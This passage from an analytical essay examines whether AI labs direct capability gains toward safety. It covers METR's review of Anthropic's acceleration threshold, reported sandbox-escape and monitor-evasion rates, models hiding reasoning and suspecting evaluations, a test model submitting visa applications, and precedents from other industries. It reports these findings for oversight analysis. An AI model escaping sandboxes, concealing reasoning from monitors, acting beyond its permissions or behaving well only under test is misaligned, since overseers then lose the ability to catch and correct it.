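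In the published version, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions. The redacted material includes estimates of how fast training methods are improving, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a reasonable concern for safety as well as for profit, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help others do it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, who oversees the scaling policy at Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

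### How close is too close to a threshold?

The assessment also tested Anthropic's new system of risk reports, which had replaced the promise to pause. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February 2026 report about AI automating AI research and found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse.

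The July 2026 version of Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. It applies when progress is, or Anthropic expects it to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said a higher true figure seemed plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

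METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also found the public report understated the acceleration. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

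A reactor owner who could measure power only to within 2% had to assume that the reactor was running 2% above its licensed level. METR's range for Anthropic runs from 35% below the central estimate to 50% above it. Under the same rule, Anthropic would have had to act as if it had crossed a threshold of 2 well before its best estimate reached 2. Instead, it treated 1.97 as below the threshold, which leaves no allowance for error. This was not reckless, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, but the warning is of little use if the company waits until it is sure that the threshold has been crossed.

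### Better behaviour, weaker oversight

Whether the margin has grown depends on how the models behave and whether anyone can catch them when they misbehave. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports a large improvement in behaviour in Anthropic's tests, which used a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a model can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November.

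The evidence on oversight points the other way. On 2 December AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

One such property is that models have had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which has let a monitor read it. When AISI gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.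 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives these figures and those from another test, in which AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning.

| What the testers measured | Earlier models | Recent model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the model went outside a weakened sandbox | 39% (Mythos 5) | 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) | Anthropic |
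| Attempted escapes that succeeded unnoticed, from the weakest sandbox | Under 15% | 45% (Mythos 5.2) | AISI |
| Hardest problems solved without written working, in student time | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) | AISI |

The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. AISI also tested a version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

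The two results for Mythos 5.2 are compatible because Anthropic's test mostly measures how often a model breaks the rules, while AISI's measures how well it can hide when told to. As a rough combined estimate, if 39% of scenarios led to a violation and 15% of violations went unnoticed, about 6% of scenarios would contain an unnoticed violation. With 3.1% and 45%, it would be 1.4%. On these numbers, the improvement in behaviour outweighs the loss of oversight, and unnoticed violations fall by a factor of about four.

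The figures come from different tests with different monitors, so 1.4% isn't a real estimate. But the calculation does show that the most important number is how often the model breaks the rules. If Mythos 5.2 did so in 13% of real situations instead of 3.1%, the whole improvement would be gone. The 3.1% may be too low, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. Anthropic accepts that such suspicion makes real behaviour harder to predict.

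The lower violation rate therefore depends on the model behaving well, while the safeguards that would work even if it didn't are getting weaker. An engineer would be uneasy about that trade even if total risk had fallen.

### Putting AI to work on alignment

Labs can also use a capability gain to improve safety directly, by having AI do safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

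In this study, the same kind of capacity that speeds up model building also produced better safety methods. OpenAI expects something similar in security. It thinks models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

But the agents had a great advantage because somebody had already defined each failure and found a way to measure it. They could try an idea, look at the score and try again. Much safety research consists of working out what to measure, or judging whether a plan would hold up against a model cleverer than any that exists. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the authors estimated 77% for humans. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, with two scoring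 near chance and one below it.

METR measured Anthropic's acceleration on well-specified tasks because a computer can grade them. Capabilities research has more of these tasks than safety research does, since a lab can see within hours whether a change made a model better at programming or mathematics. Even if a lab gave both kinds of research the same number of AI agents, its capabilities research might therefore speed up more, and its safety margin could shrink without anyone deciding to use the gain to move faster.

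## What has moved capacity toward safety in computing and other industries?

Safety research can fall behind without anyone deciding that it should. In several older industries, which have faced this problem for longer, a manager, regulator or legislature has deliberately moved part of a capability gain toward safety. Some of these efforts faded once the crisis that prompted them had passed, but others have lasted for decades, such as Intel's turn to formal proof after the Pentium bug.

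### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In the summer and autumn of 2001, the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's web server software. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, the company's chairman, sent every employee a memo that ranked security above new features. He gave a commercial reason, writing that features "won't matter unless customers trust our software". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo with a sour commentary. Gates had praised a change that stopped viruses from spreading through the e-mail program Outlook, and The Register replied that getting that change had taken years of public humiliation.

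One Microsoft team had already shown how to carry out such an order. In late 2001, the developers of a core part of .NET, the company's new programming platform, stopped all other work until they thought that part was secure enough to ship. Windows came next. According to Steve Lipner, who ran security assurance at Microsoft, about four people trained the 8,500 employees who contributed to Windows in the last week of January 2002, using a room that held 950. Those employees then worked only on security from 1 February to the end of March (Stevenson, *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*).

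The Windows team began with threat models, which list what an attacker might want, how they could reach it and what would stop them. The team then reviewed code, attacked its own system and switched off features that few people needed. A developer had to sign off on every file in Windows. Fixing and testing continued for months afterwards, and by July the teams behind Office, SQL Server and several other products had each paused development for one to two months.

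Two months of work by 8,500 people is about 1,400 person-years, or 70 times the labour behind the seL4 proof. But if a version of Windows takes two years to develop, two months is only about 8% of its developers' time.

The halt was also improvised. Lipner recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that it was chaotic and that the early threat-modelling methods were "pretty awful". Microsoft couldn't stop work on Windows every time it worried about security, so in July 2004 it launched a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*.

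*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the process. A product team gets an adviser from a central security team when it starts planning, and it makes threat models during design. While writing the code, it uses fuzzing and static analysis, the kind of tool that NASA's managers neglected. When the features are finished, it reviews the old code as well as the new. Two to six months before completion, the central team does a final review. If that review finds a pattern of flaws, the product team is supposed to go back to the stage that let them through, because fixing only the flaws it found would leave the cause in place.

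Microsoft made the process mandatory for software that handles personal data, connects to a network or is meant for use in organisations. It exempted games for very young children.

Some of the protections used almost no capacity. Lipner said that a compiler setting that catches many buffer overruns (writes past the end of a block of memory) barely affected speed. Others made Windows less convenient. When Lipner tried to copy his own files to another machine, he got "Access Denied" because his colleagues had changed the default for shared folders from full access to read-only.

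The early results were good. Microsoft issued only one security bulletin for the new version of its web server in the two years after releasing it with Windows Server 2003, and that bulletin was about a component most users didn't have installed. Lipner and Howard thought it was too soon for firm conclusions. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) had pointed out that progress on trustworthiness, Gates's goal, is much harder to measure than progress on features.

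Microsoft accepted delays as part of the tradeoff for the improvement. Lipner expected Windows Server in late 2002, but it came out in April 2003. The company then took developers off Vista, the next version of Windows, to finish a large security update for Windows XP, and Vista didn't reach consumers until 2007.

### The same company, twenty years later

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the e-mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US Commerce Secretary. They did it with a stolen Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the tokens that prove a user has signed in. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack. (The Board was a US panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major hacks.)

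Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when the company stopped after a large cloud outage, before it had finished a system to replace them automatically. This protected reliability but weakened security. A separate flaw let the key, meant for consumer accounts, also open business and government accounts.

The Board found that Google, Amazon and Oracle had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google had rebuilt its sign-in system after the attack on Gmail accounts that it disclosed in January 2010. Microsoft also charged customers extra for the log that exposed the 2023 attack. The State Department noticed the intruders because it had bought the premium licence, which included that log. Microsoft had in effect turned a safety measure into a paid feature, and the Board recommended that cloud companies stop charging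 for such logs.

The Board quoted Gates's memo and wrote that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". It advised the company's leaders to consider giving feature development lower priority than security until security had substantially improved.

The memo's effect therefore partly lasted. Microsoft still had the Security Development Lifecycle, but that process was built around product releases and could miss an old key in a running cloud service. The organisation behind the memo had also weakened. In 2014 Microsoft closed its Trustworthy Computing group as a separate unit and spread its staff across other divisions.

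Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it as the Board's findings came out. By April 2025 it had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 31,000 person-years, or 22 times the labour that went into the Windows halt of 2002. Averaged over the 17 or so months since November 2023, it is roughly 22,000 people at a time, or nearly 10% of a workforce of about 228,000. The share of engineers must have been higher, since the workforce figure includes sales and office staff.

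Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the programme's objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds that phishing-resistant sign-in methods now cover 99.97% of the company's user and device combinations, and that it has shut down 1.4 million unused apps. These changes are worthwhile, but Microsoft chose which figures to publish, and they mostly count protections installed and don't show how much harder it has become to break in.

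*Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, on the technology site Thurrott, made a sharper complaint about an earlier update. It disputed Microsoft's claim to the largest security effort in history because, unlike in 2002, the company had not stopped developing its main products. The new effort involves much more labour than the 2002 one, but Microsoft was hurrying to add AI to its products at the same time. Gates asked the company to choose security over features, and a company that can pay for both hasn't had to make that choice. The Board can't check the outcome because the US government dismissed all its members in January 2025.

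### Keeping part of the processor empty

Goddard, the NASA centre where flight software didn't keep growing, also has rules for how much of a spacecraft's computer to leave unused. Engineers calculate the margin as

(capacity allocated to the software − capacity used) ÷ capacity allocated.

They check it at a series of project reviews. The figures below come from the 2016 and 2025 editions of NASA Goddard's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems*.

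| Margin to keep free | Requirements review | Preliminary design | Critical design | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average processor use | 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Working memory | 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Deadlines, 2016 edition | 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Deadlines, 2025 edition | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

The deadline rows concern tasks that must finish on time. If a task has 50 milliseconds and needs 20, its margin is 60%.

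The margins start high because nobody yet knows exactly what the software will have to do. They shrink as measurements replace estimates, and what remains at launch is for repairs in flight. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, needed such a repair when a memory chip failed in 2023. No single free space was big enough for the lost code, so engineers split it into pieces and fitted those into several gaps.

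Other NASA centres set different margins. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) asks teams to leave 75% of processor capacity unused when they select the processor and 20% at launch, according to NASA's software engineering handbook. Software that starts at JPL's limit can therefore grow 3.2-fold before launch, from 25% of the processor to 80%, compared with 1.4-fold at Goddard, from 50% to 70%. JPL builds more first-of-a-kind spacecraft, and their software often grows a great deal. Its rule also applies early enough to affect which processor the team buys.

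These reserves are only partly for safety. Goddard's engineers want room to fix faults after launch and to add capabilities. A reserve delays the decision about how to use capacity until people know more, and they may then use it for a feature.

The rule has also become weaker. In 2016 the wording was that projects "shall" maintain the margins, although even then the figures weren't hard limits, and a team needed a waiver only if the shortage meant missing a performance requirement. The 2025 edition turned Goddard's rules from requirements into guidelines and dropped most of the waiver process, though engineers still have to explain departures at reviews. The margin for deadlines at launch fell from 30% to 10%, while those for the processor and working memory stayed the same. Goddard may have had good technical reasons for the new figure, but the edition's list of revisions doesn't give any.

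### Proof before flight

A spacecraft team at Goddard that misses a margin can explain why and continue, but an aircraft maker can't sell an airliner until a regulator has approved it, including its software.

Makers of aircraft software normally follow an industry standard called DO-178C, which requires more checking the more harm a failure could do. Software whose failure could cause a crash has to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for software whose failure would be a minor nuisance.

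For the most critical software, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program may deploy an engine's thrust reverser only if the wheels are on the ground, the engine is idling and the pilot has pulled the lever. Testers need four tests, one with all three conditions true and three that each make a different condition false. This keeps the work manageable because as few as 11 tests can be enough for ten conditions, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

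Multicore chips, which have several processors, or cores, and became common in PCs after 2004, are an example of new capacity that is hard to verify. Aircraft suppliers began adopting them in the early 2010s, partly for speed and partly because older chips were going out of production. The cores share memory and connections, so a program on one core can slow down a program on another. *AMC 20-193* (2022), from the European aviation regulator EASA, warns that this interference could leave safety-critical software without enough time to finish.

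Suppose a flight-control calculation must finish within 10 milliseconds and takes 6 when it runs alone. If another core is using the memory heavily, the same calculation might take 11. The chip does more work per second than the old one, but the aircraft is less safe. The maker therefore has to find every way the cores can interfere with each other and show that the calculation still finishes on time in the worst case. Or it can switch off all but one core, which gives up three quarters of the processing power on a four-core chip.

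The American counterpart, the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), describes one acceptable way to satisfy the rules and isn't legally binding, so a maker can propose another. *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193* (Sharp, Standish and colleagues, 2026) reports that multicore chips are still difficult to use in the most critical aircraft systems. Aviation has gone without much of a capability gain that phones and PCs used almost immediately, because aviation manufacturers first had to show that they could control it.

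The rate of fatal airline accidents has fallen by more than 90% since the 1960s. Certification contributed to this, along with better engines, radar, training and accident investigation, but it has also had serious failures. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counteract it. The software did what its specification required, so tests against the specification couldn't reveal the error. The American regulator had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees.

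The burden of approval probably made the design worse too. Certifying a new aircraft takes longer than certifying a change to an old one, and airlines wanted to avoid retraining their pilots. Boeing therefore put larger engines on an aircraft first certified in 1967 and added the software to make the new version handle like its predecessors.

### How two engines earned longer routes

From 1953, American rules generally kept two-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case an engine failed. Jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines of the time. In 1985 the regulator began to allow 120 minutes for aircraft and airlines that met extra conditions, and in 1988 it allowed 180. This system, called ETOPS (extended operations), let airlines fly two-engine aircraft straight across oceans.

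The maker first has to show that its combination of aircraft and engine is reliable enough, usually measured by how often engines shut down in flight across the worldwide fleet. Each airline then needs its own approval, which requires special maintenance and flight planning. The regulator keeps watching the shutdown rate and can shorten the permitted distance if it rises.

The limits on the shutdown rate get stricter as the routes get longer. A simple calculation shows what this does to the risk of losing both engines. On an eight-hour flight, the chance that one of two engines shuts down is about 2 × 8 × *r*, where *r* is the rate per engine-hour. The chance that the other one then fails during a diversion of *T* hours is *r* × *T*. Multiplying them gives

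risk per flight ≈ 16 × *T* × *r*².

| Longest diversion | Highest shutdown rate allowed | Flights per double failure |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours | 12.5 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours | 52 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours | 114 million |

Airlines could fly 2.75 times as far from an airport, and the calculated risk still fell to a ninth of its earlier level. Better engines therefore allowed both a feature and a wider safety margin, because the risk rises with the square of the engine shutdown rate but only in direct proportion to the length of the diversion.

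The calculation assumes that the two engines fail independently, but sometimes they don't. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus lost both engines over the Atlantic when a fuel leak emptied its tanks. It glided to a landing in the Azores, and everyone on board survived. Some ETOPS rules address such shared causes. For example, they limit when the same mechanic can do the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit, since he could make the same mistake twice.

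In 2018, regulators cut the ETOPS limit for some Boeing 787s from 330 minutes to 140 after problems with their Rolls-Royce engines, and airlines had to change routes. But regulators have also been under pressure to grant approval faster. Boeing's 777 received approval for 180 minutes when it entered service in 1995, based on an intensive test programme instead of years of passenger service. That approval worked out well, though it relied on tests to reveal what regulators had previously learned from ordinary use.

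### A budget for failure

Google uses an error budget to choose between reliability and new releases. It sets a target for a service, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly, and allows the team to fail on the remaining 0.1%.

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% availability target allows 43.2 minutes of complete failure. If one release takes the whole service down for 20 minutes and another breaks a quarter of requests for 40 minutes, which counts as 10, the team has 13.2 minutes left. If its next release could plausibly cause another 20-minute outage, the team should wait or try the release on 1% of users first, where the same failure would use 0.2 minutes.

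If a service misses its reliability target, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service is back within the target. The team can still release urgent repairs and security fixes. Developers and reliability engineers agree on the rule in advance so they don't argue about each launch. The rule also gives developers a reason to care about reliability, because outages can delay their features.

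An error budget limits how much a service can fail, but it encourages the team to use the whole allowance. If better tools let the team undo a bad release in 5 minutes instead of 20, it can make four times as many bad releases within the same budget, and users will see no improvement in reliability. Google thinks this is usually right, because someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell a service that is 99.99% reliable from one that is 99.999% reliable.

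Chubby, an internal Google service, failed so rarely that other teams began to build products that couldn't work without it. Its engineers started deliberately taking it down in any quarter when it had comfortably beaten its reliability target. This resembles Rasmussen's advice to show people where the limit of safe operation is and let them practise near it.

The method suits failures that are brief, easy to count and over when the service recovers. Many other companies have copied it for such failures. It would be a poor way to manage leaks of private messages, because the harm continues after engineers fix the fault. A strict uptime target can also weaken security, as may have happened when Microsoft stopped replacing its keys after an outage.

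### When fuel rules tightened

Knittel estimates that car makers put only about a quarter of their possible improvement into fuel economy between 1980 and 2006. American fuel rules help explain why. Congress introduced them in 1975 after an oil crisis, and the standard for cars rose from 18 miles per gallon in 1978 to 27.5 in 1985, where it still was in 2010. Once makers had met it, they could put almost all further progress into weight and power, which buyers wanted while petrol was cheap.

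In 2007 Congress required cars and light trucks to average at least 35 miles per gallon by 2020. Knittel calculated that automakers could meet this target by doing little more than stopping the growth in weight and power. He thought they could also meet the stricter standards the Obama administration announced soon afterwards, but only with noticeably smaller or less powerful vehicles.

The average fuel economy of new vehicles rose by about 40% between 2004 and 2023, even though weight and power kept rising. Carmakers improved their technology faster, sold more hybrid and electric cars, and traded credits. Petrol prices had also gone up, so fuel economy rules don't explain all of the improvement. But clearly more of the technical gain went to fuel economy than in the twenty years when the standard didn't change.

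An outcome standard lets engineers choose the cheapest way to reach the target, and they sometimes find one lawmakers didn't intend. Light trucks had an easier fuel-economy target than cars, so Chrysler designed the PT Cruiser, a small family car, to qualify as a truck. Later rules gave larger vehicles easier targets, which reduced the incentive to make them smaller. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted to fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A similar concern is that AI models may behave safely only when they detect that they are being tested.

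A target for one outcome can also worsen another. Some carmakers met the early fuel economy standards by building smaller, lighter cars, which protected their occupants less. A committee of the US National Academies estimated in 2002 that this had probably led to 1,300 to 2,600 additional deaths in 1993, though two of its members disagreed.

The rules have also proved reversible. In July 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing the fuel standards to zero, and in December the government proposed lowering the standards.

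### Europe makes software companies responsible

For most of the history of software, a maker could release a flawed product and leave its customers to bear the losses. Two new European laws are meant to change that. Both cover software in general, not just AI.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to nearly all products with digital parts that companies sell in the EU, from baby monitors to operating systems. It became law in December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027, when makers will have to ship products without known exploitable flaws, choose secure default settings and normally provide security updates for at least five years. The largest fines will be €15 million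 or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act also addresses the problem that curl's volunteers face. A company that finds a flaw in a free library it uses must report the flaw to the maintainers and share any fix it has written.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, so a person harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The harm can be an injury, damage to property or the loss of personal data. A maker can be liable for failing to supply a security update. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that its product was defective if the company refuses. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date.

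The made-up firm from earlier shows why liability could matter. With the same protection, it caused losses four times as large when it paid for only half of them as when it paid for all of them. Real liability will fall far short of making a firm pay for everything. The Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business, and many victims will never find out which product let the attacker in.

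It is too early to know whether either law works. The ban on shipping known exploitable flaws could discourage companies from looking for them. The Act tries to prevent this by requiring regular security tests, but it will let most makers assess their own products. A company could produce the required documents and learn little about its software, much as sellers looked for lenient evaluators under the Common Criteria.

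### Why some of these measures lasted

The Windows halt ended after two months, while aircraft certification and ETOPS have shaped every new airliner for decades. One difference is that each product needs certification, and someone outside the product team can refuse it, so the process doesn't depend on anyone's enthusiasm. Microsoft recreated part of this with its final security review, which has lasted longer than the group that championed it. A rule relies more on people continuing to agree with it when nobody can refuse permission, as under Goddard's new guidelines.

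ETOPS and error budgets also reward safety work with something the business wants. An airline with reliable engines can fly shorter routes, and a team with few outages can release more. This gives managers a reason to pay for safety even without a recent disaster.

The measures also respond differently to further progress.

| Measure | What happens when capacity grows |
|---|---|
| A two-month halt | Nothing, unless someone orders another |
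| Goddard's percentage margins | The reserve grows in proportion |
| A fixed fuel standard | Makers can use all further progress for other things |
| ETOPS | Longer routes need a lower shutdown rate |
| An error budget | Extra reliability can go into more releases |

A fixed target moves capacity toward safety only until makers reach it. After that, somebody has to raise it, which took more than twenty years with fuel economy. A target set as a percentage of capacity rises automatically as capacity grows, but it will still be too small if the hazard grows faster. ETOPS works best because it ties the risk it permits to evidence about failures. This is possible only because aircraft engines rarely fail, always fail visibly and fly millions of hours a year, which gives regulators a good estimate of the failure rate, whereas software security has no equivalent of the in-flight shutdown.

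These few famous cases can't establish how often any of the methods works, because less famous failures would be harder to find. But they do show that the costs fall unevenly. If meeting a rule costs every company €200,000, a company with a million customers pays 20 cents per customer, while one with a thousand pays €200 per customer. Strict rules can therefore protect large companies from new competitors, including those with safer products. Europe's Cyber Resilience Act includes some help for small firms and exempts volunteers who don't sell their software, but a two-person company selling a smart doorbell must still meet the same basic security requirements as Apple.

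## Which pressures now push AI labs toward safety?

Europe's new software laws cover chatbots and smart doorbells in much the same way. AI labs are also subject to laws written specifically for them, have made promises to governments, and face pressure from evaluators, investors, employees and courts. Most of these pressures can make a lab publish information or carry out a procedure. Very few could stop it from releasing a model, and none requires it to spend a particular amount on safety.

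### What the law can compel

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 calculations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

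SB 53 mostly lets the state fine labs for breaking promises they used to make voluntarily. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Each lab also chooses what to promise in its framework, so the risk of fines gives it a reason to promise less. In the law's second month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The law didn't prevent that change, though it may not have contributed to it either, since Anthropic gave other reasons.

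New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been the closest thing in American law to a required safety margin for AI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act closer to California's law.

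The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Models trained with more than 10^25 calculations are presumed to be in this group. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

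The EU AI Act's duty to reduce risk is stronger than a duty only to describe it. But the Act sets no minimum for compute, staff or testing time, and its Code of Practice calls for an "appropriate" margin without saying how to measure it. The effort required will therefore depend on what the Commission is willing to reject.

### What Washington asks for

The United States has no comparable federal law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting labs to give security agencies access to their most capable models for cyber work, up to 30 days before release. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

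On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A forced withdrawal is far stronger than anything California can order. But export controls exist to protect national security, and nobody has published a safety standard that labs could build toward.

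The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed it. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) treats the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

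The Accord had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies accepted in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

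The auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadlines with a safety team of two people, an auditor who hasn't started and a timetable that runs to 2030. The labs already have safety teams, so the auditors are probably the most valuable part. But each company hires its own, and under the Common Criteria that arrangement led sellers to look for lenient evaluators. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's own proposals for federal law would require at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

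The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, oversees the Accord. Its first action followed an incident in which a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told labs to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

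| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks of a lab | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Publish a framework and follow it, report on models and incidents | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Yes |
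| US order on early access | Voluntary | Give agencies access before release | No, but export controls have |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with deadlines in December and January | Form a team, hire an auditor, set internal standards | No |

### Evaluators, investors, staff and courts

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly the access an employee has. The idea comes from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to using embedded evaluators in September 2026, and METR's study of Anthropic's research is the best evidence so far of what they can do. METR found that a public risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Within four weeks of METR publishing its assessment, Anthropic announced several measures to slow itself down. The timing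 suggests that METR had some influence, but Anthropic had been able to limit what METR could check and publish.

Investors mostly push labs away from safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes pressure on labs to release models fast enough to keep up with rivals. Anthropic's shares, which first traded in November, had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before it announced the slowdown. In early trading on the day of the announcement, they were up about 8%, at $98.85. One morning's trading proves little, but shareholders don't seem to have been alarmed by the six-week delay.

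Amodei thinks recruitment pushes labs strongly toward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but points out that candidates may name a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what matters to recruits. Customers sometimes push labs toward safety too, but they can also discourage caution, since Anthropic says its strict biological safeguards put some of them off.

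Staff can warn the public too. Trent (2026) recounts in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying that people building these systems believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Amodei published his first call for a slowdown days later, although he gave other reasons.

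Lawsuits have had a clearer effect on harm to individual users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Within days the company promised parental controls, and it launched them the next month. Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone isn't enough.

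### Amodei's two essays

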